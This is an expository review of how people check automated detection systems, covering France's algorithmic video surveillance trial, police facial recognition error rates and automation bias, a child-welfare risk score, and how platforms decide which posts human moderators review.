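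The only alert in Cannes that sent officers to the scene was for a katana, which turned out to be an unsharpened prize from a fairground stall. A camera operator who knew what the stalls were giving away might have guessed that it was a prize, but only someone next to the sword could tell whether it was sharp.

### Events that nobody counted

The organisations in the French trial rarely looked for events that the software had missed, saying they lacked the time and staff. The Comité d'évaluation accepted this explanation for crowd movements but was less convinced for simpler events. At Vaires-sur-Marne, it noticed that the police had not checked whether other patrols had crossed the zone without causing an alert. When the committee asked them to check, the police found that the two detected patrols were the only ones that day. This easy check produced one of the trial's few measurements of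 recall, though only on two cases.

A different kind of miss occurred at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, when the station was crowded but SNCF received no alert. SNCF investigated and concluded that none of the cameras set up to detect crowding could have detected it, given what they had in view. The classifier had made no mistake, but the alerting system had still failed. An evaluation that checks only whether the software classified its images correctly would omit such cases. Operators may know where crowds form when trains are late, but this helps only if someone asks them when choosing the cameras.

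### Why most operators wanted to keep the software

Nearly all the RATP and SNCF staff who spoke to the Comité d'évaluation favoured permanent use of the software and found it simple to use. In an internal SNCF survey, five of the six video operators wanted the trials to continue. One operator did not mind the false alerts because their cause was always clear.

Their workload helps explain this. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras in stations and on trains but only a few dozen video operators. According to Île-de-France Mobilités, the Paris region's transport authority, operators had used ordinary cameras only to check alarms from elsewhere, because nobody could watch every camera. Automated alerts gave operators a chance to find problems themselves. The Comité d'évaluation also reports that RATP halved the time it took to intervene after an alert.

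Opinion among the police was more mixed. One Paris officer called the software "perhaps the future, not the present". Officers in Cannes found the film festival test discouraging but were satisfied with the later ones, after the town raised the alert threshold and gave them a workstation where they could do other work at the same time.

This is good evidence that operators can tolerate the alerts, but weaker evidence that the software makes stations safer. The groups were small, and all the SNCF participants had volunteered. The operators also could not know how many events the software had missed.

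Many operators wanted the detector to do more. SNCF operators suggested automatic real-time searches for people, and RATP proposed following individuals without biometric data. Both would help answer the question operators in Neyland's project had asked about where a bag's owner had gone.

The Paris police wanted to set up alerts at short notice. During the Olympics, something damaged fibre-optic cables near the Château de Vincennes three nights in a row. The police considered using the software to detect when the culprit approached, but the law did not strictly cover the case and the paperwork would have taken too long. Instead, people looked through the camera footage and found a beech marten. An alert might have shown them where in the recording to look, but someone would still have had to recognise that an animal was chewing the cables.

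### The French law since the Games

The 2023 law authorised the trial until 31 March 2025, and Article 35 of the bill for the 2030 Winter Games provided for an extension. Socialist deputies, who described the extension as lasting two years, proposed deleting the article in *Amendement N° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025), but the amendment failed. The deputy responsible for the bill's security provisions told the law committee of the Assemblée nationale that preparations for the 2024 Games had run short of time, and named algorithmic video as one of two examples. According to a Sénat report on their meeting, negotiators from both chambers later agreed on the extension and on more ethical support for the staff involved.

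Parliament has since passed a broader security law, RIPOST, and France's constitutional court upheld almost all of it in the summer of 2026. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), a critical summary by a digital rights group, lists algorithmic video surveillance first among the law's main measures. Lawmakers have thus continued with the technology, although the Sénat had judged the trial inconclusive.

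### What better software could supply

The software lacked some ordinary information because nobody had supplied it. Training on images from SNCF's own stations would probably enable a classifier to recognize the benches and cleaning machines. A link to the maintenance schedule could explain why someone was in a tunnel at night, but an intruder who entered during planned work might then no longer cause an alert. The Comité d'évaluation expects newer products that combine image analysis with language models to perform very well, and these may be able to use information about stations and schedules more flexibly.

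Software could also help trace where a bag came from. RATP and SNCF had planned to test a system from a European programme called Prevent, which searches for a person across cameras by features such as clothing colour and general shape. They cancelled the tests, partly because the 2023 law did not allow this kind of search. SNCF sets up a security cordon for an average of 14,000 abandoned objects a year. Its staff have 20 minutes after finding an object to look into where it came from. If the system helped them find the owner in that time, they could often avoid the cordon. But a system that can find the owner of a suitcase can also find other passengers, even without face matching, which the trial prohibited. Better engineering would not settle whether that is acceptable, because it is a political question.

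Other judgments would remain even if the software had every relevant fact, because they depend on what an organisation wants. Two competent organisations looking at the same picture would agree on whether an object is a bench, but they might disagree on whether an unattended bag deserves an alert. The Paris police did not use unattended-bag alerts because they saw little value in them on the street, while RATP and SNCF had high hopes for them in stations. A station manager would want to know about a crowd that forms because a ticket machine has broken down, but the law allowed the software to be used only for security. SNCF did not use the software in stations where nobody could respond in time, since even a correct alert about a person on the tracks would have been useless there.

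Training software on operators' past decisions might teach it an organisation's purposes, as long as circumstances stayed the same. But RATP judged only one of its 305 correct crowding alerts to be relevant, in a summer when its stations were full of security staff. A model trained on those decisions would almost never report crowds, even in an ordinary week when there might be no staff on the platform to notice them.

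## Do people catch the classifier's mistakes?

Camera operators can correct a detector when they have information it lacks, such as which guards work behind a closed gate. In live face recognition, software compares passers-by with a watchlist and alerts an operator when two faces are similar enough. The operator compares the two pictures and decides whether nearby officers should stop the person. Operators have less information to draw on here, because they have usually never met the people in the pictures. People catch some of the software's mistakes by comparing the pictures, but they seem to do better when they have other information too.

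### In the police vans

*‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion* (Fussey, Davies and Innes, 2021) combines two independent evaluations of Britain's first long trials of facial recognition. Researchers spent 35 hours with operators from South Wales Police at seven deployments and more than 50 hours with London's Metropolitan Police at six. Two operators usually worked in each surveillance van, while several officers waited on the street.

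The largest deployment was at the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff. Over four days, the software raised 2,632 alerts, and operators judged 78 of them credible, about 3 per cent. Many of the watchlist pictures were poor. South Wales Police had gathered them from several European agencies, and some were surveillance pictures of people smiling, squinting or tilting their heads. At the force's other deployments up to March 2018, operators judged 80 of 268 alerts credible, or 30 per cent. During the trial, the force received better software and raised its threshold from 0.55 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

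Operators can therefore dismiss many alerts, at least when the matched people look clearly different. But the South Wales figures record only the operators' opinions. In London, the researchers could watch each deployment throughout and note whether an identity check on the street confirmed a match.

| London deployment | Alerts | Judged credible | Confirmed by identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, 28 June 2018 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
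| Stratford, 26 July 2018 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 43 | 27 | 9 |

London's operators accepted 27 of 43 alerts (63 per cent), and identity checks confirmed nine of those. The other 18 were not all shown to be mistakes, because officers did not stop everyone. Fussey and Murray's earlier report on the same trial (2019), whose totals are each lower by one, gives the number of people stopped. Operators judged 26 of 42 alerts credible, but officers lost four of those people in the crowd. Of the 22 they stopped, 14 were the wrong person. Nobody tested the alerts that operators dismissed, so some of those may have been correct.

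An operator who calls an alert credible may only mean that it is worth a short conversation. By that standard, the police might accept being right about a third of the time. But then the identity check, rather than the operator, catches the mistake, and 14 people had to prove who they were as a result.

### How an alert creates suspicion

Fussey and colleagues argue that operators readily agree with alerts partly because the software makes the first identification. Officers on patrol form their own suspicion when they recognise a wanted person. A face recognition alert primes that suspicion, they argue, so the officer is already inclined towards a match when comparing the pictures.

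Several of their observations fit this account. Trainers in South Wales told operators to ignore the similarity score and concentrate on the faces, but operators commonly read high scores aloud. In several London cases, a high score tipped the decision towards stopping someone. When London operators disagreed, they always intervened, but South Wales operators did not always do so. An officer at one Stratford deployment described the system as "100% effective in spotting those uploaded". Even if that had been true, it would have described the software's recall, not its precision.

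Boredom may have added to the effect. Some London deployments were long days in which almost nothing happened, and Fussey and colleagues suggest that officers welcomed a rare alert because it gave them something to do.

Time pressure is another possible explanation. At the first Soho deployment, an alert scored 0.57, barely above London's threshold of 0.55. The radio and the tablets failed, so the officer ran after the suspect, who had almost crossed Leicester Square. A calmer comparison showed that the person on the watchlist had moles and a different eye colour. The officer might have noticed these differences with a working radio and another minute.

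Operators also became more sceptical with experience. In London, they rejected slightly more alerts after first judging one to be wrong. One South Wales operator came to trust the system less, frustrated that the van was producing no correct alerts while colleagues elsewhere in the city were making arrests. Like the students who answered fewer alarms when more of them were false, these operators may have accepted fewer wrong alerts without getting better at recognising them.

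### Errors per face and errors per alert

Live face recognition has spread quickly since those trials. Jacques (2025), in *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*, cites a consultancy's count of 613 deployments in England and Wales between 2015 and September 2025, 463 of them in 2024 and 2025. Police forces now report extremely low error rates, usually calculated as a share of all faces scanned.

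Western Australia's police ran a five-month trial of facial recognition in 2026. The software scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. The police divided the number of incorrect alerts by the number of scans and reported an error rate of 0.00065 per cent.

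That rate is correct, but an officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know what share of alerts are false, and a false positive rate reveals little about that. The rate would have been the same if the software had raised only nine alerts in five months and all nine had been wrong.

The published figures don't include the total number of alerts, but they allow a rough estimate. The police reported 122 arrests, contact with 146 registered sex offenders and ten people located for welfare checks. If each came from a separate alert, adding the nine errors gives 287 alerts, about 3 per cent of them false. The share would be higher if the groups overlapped, and lower if other correct alerts led to no action. Three per cent is nearly 5,000 times the police figure, but still far better than the results in London in 2018.

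Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia proposed a different measure, the share of the 122 arrested people whom courts do not convict. That share would reveal something about the quality of the arrests but little about face matching, because a court may acquit someone whom the software identified correctly.

The state's police commissioner said that each of the nine false alerts led officers to approach and question the person flagged. If someone reviewed the alerts first, they missed all nine mistakes. But the police may have left out from the count any false alerts that operators dismissed at the screen, in which case the software made more than nine mistakes. To settle this, a force would have to publish how many alerts its operators dismissed and how many people its officers stopped.

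The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2025) lists ten false alerts from about 3.1 million faces scanned in the year to September 2025, or 0.0003 per cent of faces. There were just over 2,000 alerts in total, so about one alert in 200 was false. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure a difference between groups precisely, but the pattern is a good reason to keep checking. For a later pilot in Croydon, the force announced one false alert among almost half a million faces. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force had not released the full evaluation.

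Official tables can be confusing even when their numbers are right. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025 (accessible)* (2026), published by the British government, lists faces, alerts and incorrect alerts side by side. Over three days at the port of Holyhead, the software compared 2,038 faces with a watchlist of 1,942 people and raised no alerts. The table gives an incorrect alert rate of zero for those days, which makes sense as a share of faces but not as a share of alerts, since there were none.

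The London figures are strong evidence that the software and its settings have improved since 2018, but weak evidence about the operators. When 199 alerts in 200 are correct, an operator could approve every alert without looking and be right 99.5 per cent of the time. Suppose a more careful operator catches half of the false alerts but also rejects 5 per cent of the correct ones. In 200 alerts, that operator would dismiss about ten people who were on the watchlist and have a 50 per cent chance of catching the one false alert, so overall accuracy would fall to about 95 per cent. The careful operator is worth having only if a wrongful stop does much more harm than letting a wanted person walk past.

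False alerts have also become so rare that the low-prevalence effect may make operators more likely to miss them.

### Searches after a crime

Police also use face recognition retrospectively, to identify suspects after an incident. According to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, officers take a picture of a suspect from a source such as CCTV or social media. Software compares it with images in the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records, and lists the most similar faces. An operator verifies any match and passes it to the investigating officers, who may never see the rest of the list.

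This is harder in one respect than checking a live alert, because a search through millions of faces can find a stranger who looks very like the suspect, even if the suspect has never been in the database. The officer also doesn't have the person there to show identity documents. Protection against a false match comes from further enquiries, for example into where the person was at the time.

British officials have relied heavily on that protection. In tests, the National Physical Laboratory found that the algorithm used with the national database made more false matches for some ethnic groups. At one setting, searches wrongly returned a match for 0.04 per cent of white subjects, 4.0 per cent of Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent of Black subjects. The government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* stated that the police were nevertheless "confident"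 that training, processes and operational practices protected the public from the bias. The government also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to investigate.

The inspectors reported in November 2026 that these protections did not always work. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes their finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some also made too few enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action. Users had also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which made reliable matches less likely.

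These findings undermine the assumption that a review step will correct a biased algorithm, though they do not provide an error rate for human reviewers. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), from a company that sells face-comparison software, reports 291,341 searches by UK police, so even uncommon lapses could affect many people. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, found better compliance in live use than in retrospective searches. However, the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) notes that Essex Police paused its live deployments after finding possible accuracy and bias risks.

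### Missing checks in New York

Under the New York Police Department's patrol guide, face-recognition investigators may send a detective a possible match only after a supervisor has confirmed it. The investigators' report must also state that the match alone does not justify an arrest or a search warrant.

An audit by the city's Department of Investigation, released on 17 November 2026, found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. According to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), about a third of searches by the police department's Intelligence Division lacked the required supervisor review. The number of unreviewed searches is unclear because the two CaraComp articles disagree about which unit ran the department's roughly 26,000 searches in 2025. *Biometrics* attributes them to the Facial Identification Section, while *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) attributes them to the Intelligence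 Division.

A match may be correct even if its review is missing, but nobody can count on a second person having looked for mistakes. The Legal Aid Society (2025) had already alleged that a unit within the Intelligence Division was producing matches after the main face-recognition section had found none. If so, the unit continued searches that the first reviewers had ended without a match, possibly under less supervision.

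The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* recounts that police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after using face recognition to investigate a case of public lewdness. Williams, who is 6 feet 2, said the man police were looking for was 5 feet 6. Police held him for two days. His lawyer says prosecutors continued the case even after the defence told them it had evidence that Williams was nowhere near the scene. A court eventually dismissed the case.

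Later checks can also be less independent than they seem. CaraComp describes how detectives may build a photo lineup around the person the software suggested and show it to a witness. The software selected that person because they resembled the culprit, so an honest witness may well choose the same face for the same reason. Investigators then appear to have two pieces of evidence, but both rest on the same resemblance.

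### How well people compare strangers' faces

Field studies can't easily separate the difficulty of comparing faces from the influence of the alert. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) measured the difficulty directly, using a system that screened Australian passport applications for identity fraud. For each applicant's photograph, the software had picked the most similar faces from a large database of passport pictures. Participants had to decide which of these candidates, if any, was the applicant.

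Students missed the right person or chose the wrong one for more than half of the adult faces and more than 60 per cent of the children's faces. They did notably worse than people in earlier studies of face matching. A likely reason is that the software had already removed everyone who was easy to rule out. As face-search software improves, the strangers it returns look more like the person in the picture, so the human task gets harder.

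Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than the students, so experience alone did not help. Specialist facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points, which suggests that selection and proper training matter, although the comparison could not separate the two. White and colleagues estimated that human error could halve the accuracy a system had shown in tests of the software alone.

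Passport pictures are better than most CCTV images, so an investigator working from a blurred still may face an even harder task. But a police investigator, unlike the participants, can look for other evidence before acting.

### The effect of a displayed result

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, tested something close to the priming that Fussey and colleagues had described. They asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely two pictures were to show the same person. Some saw only the pictures. Others also saw a label with an earlier decision, match or no match, which the researchers attributed to either a computer or a person.

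The label moved the volunteers' ratings by a full step on the response scale. To find out why, the researchers measured sensitivity, which is how well someone can distinguish matching pairs from non-matching ones, separately from the criterion, which is how much resemblance someone requires before calling a pair a match. The labels left sensitivity unchanged, so the volunteers were still paying attention to the faces. But they required less resemblance when a pair was labeled "match" and more when it was labeled "no match."

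This result suggests that automation bias can affect attentive operators, not only the tired ones who stop looking, as is usually assumed. An operator may study both faces carefully and still be more likely to approve a false alert, because the label makes a weaker resemblance seem sufficient. Telling operators to concentrate would not solve that problem.

Operators can be sensible to lean towards the software's answer when the software is usually right. But organisations often treat the operator's agreement as separate confirmation. If the alert has already influenced the operator, that agreement adds less evidence than it appears to.

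South Wales Police tried to limit this influence by telling operators to ignore the score, but hiding it would probably have worked better. Even then, operators would know that the software had flagged every pair they saw. A force could mix in pairs that it knows show different people, so that operators can't assume each pair is a likely match. This would also directly measure how many false matches each operator accepts, which none of the police figures include.

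The volunteers trusted other people less than computers to match faces, but labels from the two sources influenced them equally.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) also found that people treated human and machine advice similarly, in a very different setting. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* reports three experiments in the Netherlands about decisions on teachers' employment contracts. Participants received a negative prediction about a teacher from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other information that gave them reason to doubt it.

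In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow advice from the algorithm than from the expert. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants followed negative advice more readily when the teacher was from an ethnic minority, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers call this selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it agrees with a stereotype.

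The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants. They too showed no special deference to the algorithm, but they did not show selective adherence. The researchers ran this experiment shortly after a Dutch scandal in which the authorities, using a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused many parents of childcare-benefit fraud. They suggest the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may also have differed from the earlier participants in other ways.

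People may have trusted both the algorithm and the expert too much, so the lack of a difference between the two does not show that people scrutinised the algorithm well. The same explanation could apply to Howard and colleagues' experiment, where labels shifted judgments regardless of their source.

If selective adherence occurs in face recognition, it would make a biased algorithm's errors harder to correct. The software would raise more false matches for some ethnic groups, and operators would approve more of those matches. Nobody has shown that this happens in police vans. Fussey and colleagues' tables do not break down the operators' decisions by the ethnicity of the person flagged, and deciding on a contract is very different from comparing two pictures. A police force could check its own records to compare how often operators dismiss false alerts for each group.

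### Screeners who overrode wrong scores

The strongest evidence that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls to report possible abuse or neglect, a staff member called a screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, software has given screeners a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's history in public records. For the highest scores, the county investigates by default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

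For a time, a technical fault gave the software some wrong inputs, so it displayed wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the scores the software should have shown and compared them with the screeners' decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

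The accident made the study unusually informative because the screeners were making real decisions and did not know that anyone would later examine how they responded to the errors. But the researchers counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the software should have calculated, and even a correctly calculated score might not have reflected the true danger to the child. Screeners also followed some wrong scores and overrode some correct ones, so they were a useful but incomplete check.

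The screeners' working conditions probably explain much of the difference from the face-matching experiments. The screeners had heard what the caller was alleging, while the score came from older records. They could look up much of the same history and might notice that a very low score did not fit a family with many earlier reports. They also had the authority to disagree with the score. The study could not establish how much each condition contributed, because all the screeners worked under the same system.

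Later research supports the idea that information from outside the software matters. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues analysed four years of decisions at the hotline and interviewed screeners for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the rates at which it investigated reports about Black and white children would have differed by 20 percentage points. With the screeners' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points. Screeners said they considered the whole situation and made allowances for what they saw as the algorithm's limitations. The smaller gap is the opposite of what selective adherence would predict, but it does not by itself show that the individual decisions were better.

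An operator in a police van has much less information. The operator compares the same two pictures that the software has already compared, often within seconds. Additional information helps only if it bears on who the person is. Fussey and colleagues saw some officers consider the offence listed on the watchlist, which could make an alert seem more urgent but not make the match more likely to be correct. A recorded height, a distinctive tattoo or evidence that the wanted person was already in prison would be more useful. In Williams's case, the reported difference in height was eight inches, which a detective could have checked before making an arrest.

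## How do platforms decide which posts a person reviews?

In a surveillance van, every face-match alert goes to an operator, but large social media platforms handle far more material than their moderators could look at. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes from the inside how Facebook handles billions of posts a day with thousands of reviewers, who need anything from a few seconds to many minutes for each case. Software therefore settles many cases alone, and the platform has to decide which ones to pass to a person. A sensible choice depends on how likely a post is to break the rules, how serious each kind of mistake would be, and how much time the moderators have.

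### The routes a post can take

Some software looks only for material the platform has already identified. SHARE Foundation's *Forgotten humans-in-the-loop* describes its use on extremist texts, copyrighted films and videos of mass shootings. The software computes a short fingerprint of each upload, called a perceptual hash, and compares it with a database of fingerprints. The hash changes little if someone crops or compresses the file. A match in effect repeats an earlier decision about the same material, including any mistake in that decision. Users try to evade matching by speeding up the sound or covering a picture with squares and glitter.

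Platforms need a classifier to assess new material. TSPA, a professional association for people who work in platform safety, gives an example with two thresholds. The software removes a post by itself if the classifier's score is above 0.99, queues it for a moderator if the score is between 0.8 and 0.99, and otherwise does nothing. Automatic removal is fast, but one bad rule can affect many people before anyone notices. In March 2021, for example, Twitter suspended users for up to 12 hours for writing the word "Memphis".

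Posts with low scores can still reach a moderator if users report them. Reports catch things the classifier missed, but people can abuse them. Instagram users have described losing their accounts after scammers organised large numbers of false reports. At Facebook, each report or classifier alert creates a separate review job, so two reports of one post can produce two jobs, and a report about a whole page may produce a job for each of several posts on it.

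An appeal brings a post to a person after the decision. Platforms usually automate appeals less than other steps because appeals are a check on the software, and in some places the law also regulates them.

### When a review is worth its cost

TSPA notes that platforms may set their thresholds based on the rate of false positives they will accept or on how many posts their staff can review. If staff time has a fixed price, a short calculation gives the thresholds they should use.

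Suppose that a post breaks the rules with probability *p*. Leaving up a post that breaks the rules costs 50, and removing a harmless post costs 20. A review costs 2, which covers the moderator's time and the strain of the work. The numbers are invented, but the method works with any others. The expected costs are:

- leave the post up: 50*p*
- remove it: 20(1 − *p*)
- send it to a moderator who is always right: 2

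Leaving the post up costs less than reviewing it when 50*p* < 2, which means *p* < 0.04. Removing it costs less than reviewing it when 20(1 − *p*) < 2, which means *p* > 0.90. A person should review all posts in between. Without moderators, the platform would need only one threshold, at about 0.29, where leaving the post up and removing it cost the same.

Moderators make mistakes. If they decide wrongly 10 per cent of the time, a review costs 2, plus 0.1 × 50*p* for the violations they leave up and 0.1 × 20(1 − *p*) for the harmless posts they remove. The total is 4 + 3*p*, which narrows the range in which a post is worth reviewing to values of *p* between about 0.085 and 0.70.

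| Probability of a violation | Leave | Remove | Review, no errors | Review, 10% errors | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.0 | 19.6 | 2.0 | 4.1 | Leave |
| 0.06 | 3.0 | 18.8 | 2.0 | 4.2 | Review only if moderators make no errors; otherwise leave |
| 0.30 | 15.0 | 14.0 | 2.0 | 4.9 | Review |
| 0.80 | 40.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.4 | Review only if moderators make no errors; otherwise remove |
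| 0.95 | 47.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.9 | Remove |

The review band narrows more at the top because moderators who misjudge a likely violation usually leave it online, which is the worse error in this example. If moderators were wrong about 43 per cent of the time, no post would be worth reviewing, even though they would still be right more often than not.

The calculation assumes that a score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of a violation, which is often untrue. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments and tried it on Reddit. Only 58 per cent of the Reddit comments it scored above 0.93 were toxic. A platform that used such scores to remove everything above 0.90 would be wrong about four times in ten, not the one in ten at most that the calculation implies.

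To find this out, someone has to check posts that the rule would leave to the software. Makhijani and colleagues simulated a system that sent a sample of the classifier's decisions to reviewers, and found that the system misclassified fewer harmful posts as the sample grew. Each extra check takes time from the ordinary queue, but without these checks, a platform gets new human labels only for posts that its classifier or users have already flagged.

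### More posts than reviewers

If moderators can't review the whole band, they should start with the posts where a review saves the most compared with the better automatic choice. With the costs above and perfect moderators, a review saves 3 for a post with *p* at 0.10, about 12 at 0.29 and only 2 at 0.80. The savings are largest where the automatic choices have nearly equal expected costs. Those posts are not the most likely violations, and their probability is near one half only if the two kinds of mistake cost about the same.

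The number of people who will see a post changes this. Suppose a post with *p* at 0.10 is about to go viral, and leaving it up would do ten times as much harm if it breaks the rules. The platform would now remove it if it had no moderators, at a cost of 18, so a review saves 16 instead of 3. (Wrongly removing a popular post might also cost more than 20, which would make a review more valuable still.)

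Facebook's review queues use a similar approach. Makhijani and colleagues define the value of a review as the bad experiences it prevents relative to the effort it takes, and estimate it from predicted views, the severity of the violation and the review time. Their simulator, QUEST, replays past cases so that managers can test a new review order without affecting real users.

One simulation ranked posts for review by their predicted number of views, multiplied by a weight if the post seemed to be about civic matters, health or COVID-19. With a higher weight, reviewers saw more of the widely viewed posts on these topics but fewer widely viewed posts overall. A moderate weight of about 4 achieved at least half of the possible gain on these topics with only a modest loss elsewhere. Managers can use the simulator to see how large that loss is, but they still have to decide whether a health rumour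 matters more than a threat with the same audience.

A strict order of priority can also leave some posts waiting indefinitely, because higher-priority posts keep arriving. One of Facebook's formulas therefore raised a post's priority the longer it waited. Another simulation compared strict ranking with a system that reserved 40 per cent of reviewers' time for less valuable queues. Strict ranking did better when reviewers were scarce, but reserving time did better when there were more of them.

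A small increase in workload can greatly increase waiting times. In one simulation, managers considered giving another queue to a Texas office with 1,660 available reviewer hours. The extra queue raised the workload from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, about 3 per cent, but the average time to a decision rose from 189 to 1,343 seconds, because reviewers who are busy 99.6 per cent of the time have almost no slack when posts arrive in a burst. The simulations come from the company that runs the system, and some figures are disguised, so they are better evidence of how the trade-offs work than of how well Facebook handled them.

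### The most toxic posts or the most doubtful ones?

Many platforms send moderators the posts with the highest toxicity scores. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared this with sending the posts the software was least certain about. It measured uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability that a post is toxic. This value is highest when *p* is one half.

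The researchers, from Google and its Jigsaw unit, trained several classifiers on Wikipedia discussions and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on about a million comments from news sites. For each method, they let a simulated moderator correct between 0.1 and 20 per cent of the comments. They then counted how many of the reviewed comments the software would otherwise have got wrong, a share they call review efficiency. The accuracy of the whole system follows from it:

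accuracy with review = accuracy of the software + share reviewed × review efficiency

If moderators review 5 per cent of comments and correct the 40 per cent of those that the software got wrong, they fix its decisions on 2 per cent of all comments. If the software alone is right about 92 per cent of comments, this raises accuracy to 94 per cent.

Sending moderators the comments the classifier was unsure about raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. On the Wikipedia comments, this improved the combined system of software and moderators more than any change of classifier did. The combined system improved less than review efficiency, by about 0.01 on one standard measure that runs from 0 to 1 and 0.05 on another, partly because moderators saw only a small share of the comments.

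The efficiency advantage disappeared when moderators reviewed a large share of comments. The classifiers wrongly flagged a larger share of non-toxic comments than they missed of toxic ones, so a moderator who worked far enough down the list of toxic comments eventually found more mistakes. This happened sooner on the news sites, where only about 2.5 per cent of comments were toxic.

The better order also depends on what happens to posts that nobody reviews. Kivlichan and colleagues assumed that the software would decide them. On a platform where only a person may remove a post, every unreviewed post stays up, and a review saves 50*p* − 2 in the earlier example. That saving keeps rising with *p*, so moderators there should see the most likely violations first. The researchers suggest that such platforms review a mixture of toxic and uncertain posts.

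The simulated moderator was always right, which probably makes sending uncertain comments to a person look more effective than it is. Comments that confuse a classifier, such as sarcasm or a slur that a group has reclaimed, may also confuse people. The method also misses mistakes that the classifier makes with high confidence. For example, a classifier that has wrongly learned to treat a dialect as abusive won't mark those errors as uncertain.

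Learned deferral tries to address the first of these problems. Engineers train the software on both the posts and moderators' past decisions, so that it estimates how likely it is to be wrong and how likely a moderator is to do better. It might send an ambiguous threat to a person but decide an equally ambiguous piece of spam itself, because moderators have rarely improved on its decisions about spam. Engineers need trustworthy answers to compare with the moderators' decisions, because if those decisions are the only record, moderators seem never to make mistakes.

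### Letting moderators choose where software acts

On Reddit, volunteers run their own communities, called subreddits, and write much of the automation. A program called AutoModerator removes or reports posts that match patterns chosen by the moderators. One volunteer developed it for a gaming community, and Reddit adopted it across the site in 2015. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 other moderators about AutoModerator.

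The program does exactly what its rules specify. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019), a report on the study, describes a 2016 discussion of Donald Trump's remark about grabbing women. The rule blocked posts that quoted the remark's offensive words, and users had to ask moderators to restore the posts. But simple rules can work even in picture communities, although the program can't analyse images. A moderator of two large ones used it to catch spam by patterns in the titles.

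Moderators often can't tell how well a rule is working. Jhaver and colleagues concluded that moderators needed tools to audit their automation. Song, Lee and colleagues (2023) later built one, ModSandbox, which runs a proposed rule on existing posts so that moderators can look for likely false positives and misses before switching it on.

*The effects of machine powered content modereation* (2022), a study of 156 subreddits, found that volunteer moderators did 20.2 per cent more corrective and 14.9 per cent more supportive work with members when they delegated moderation to bots. Some of the corrective work may have been repairing the bots' mistakes, but the increase in supportive work suggests that volunteers also used the time they saved to help members.

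Crossmod, which Chandrasekharan, Gandhi and colleagues presented in 2019, uses the past decisions of many communities instead of word lists. Its classifiers were trained on removals in 100 subreddits. An earlier study by Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, had used 2.8 million removed comments to identify which norms communities share and which are specific to one or a few. Crossmod predicts how many of the communities would remove a comment, and moderators choose how much agreement it needs before it acts. Four moderators from two large subreddits reviewed a sample of comments and said they would have removed 95.3 per cent of those that Crossmod flagged. Almost all of those comments were still online, so the existing rules and user reports had missed them.

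When Lai and colleagues let their Wikipedia classifier report comments on a real subreddit, the moderators asked them to shut it down because of the false positives. Crossmod probably did better partly because it had learned from Reddit moderators, but it was also judged by a few people reviewing a sample, who are more forgiving than a team whose queue is filling up.

Their main experiment tested a compromise called conditional delegation. A person picks the kinds of comment on which the classifier seems reliable, and the classifier may act only on those. In this experiment, the person picked words. If someone chose "you", the software would report a comment containing that word only if it also judged the comment toxic. An ordinary AutoModerator rule would report every comment containing the word.

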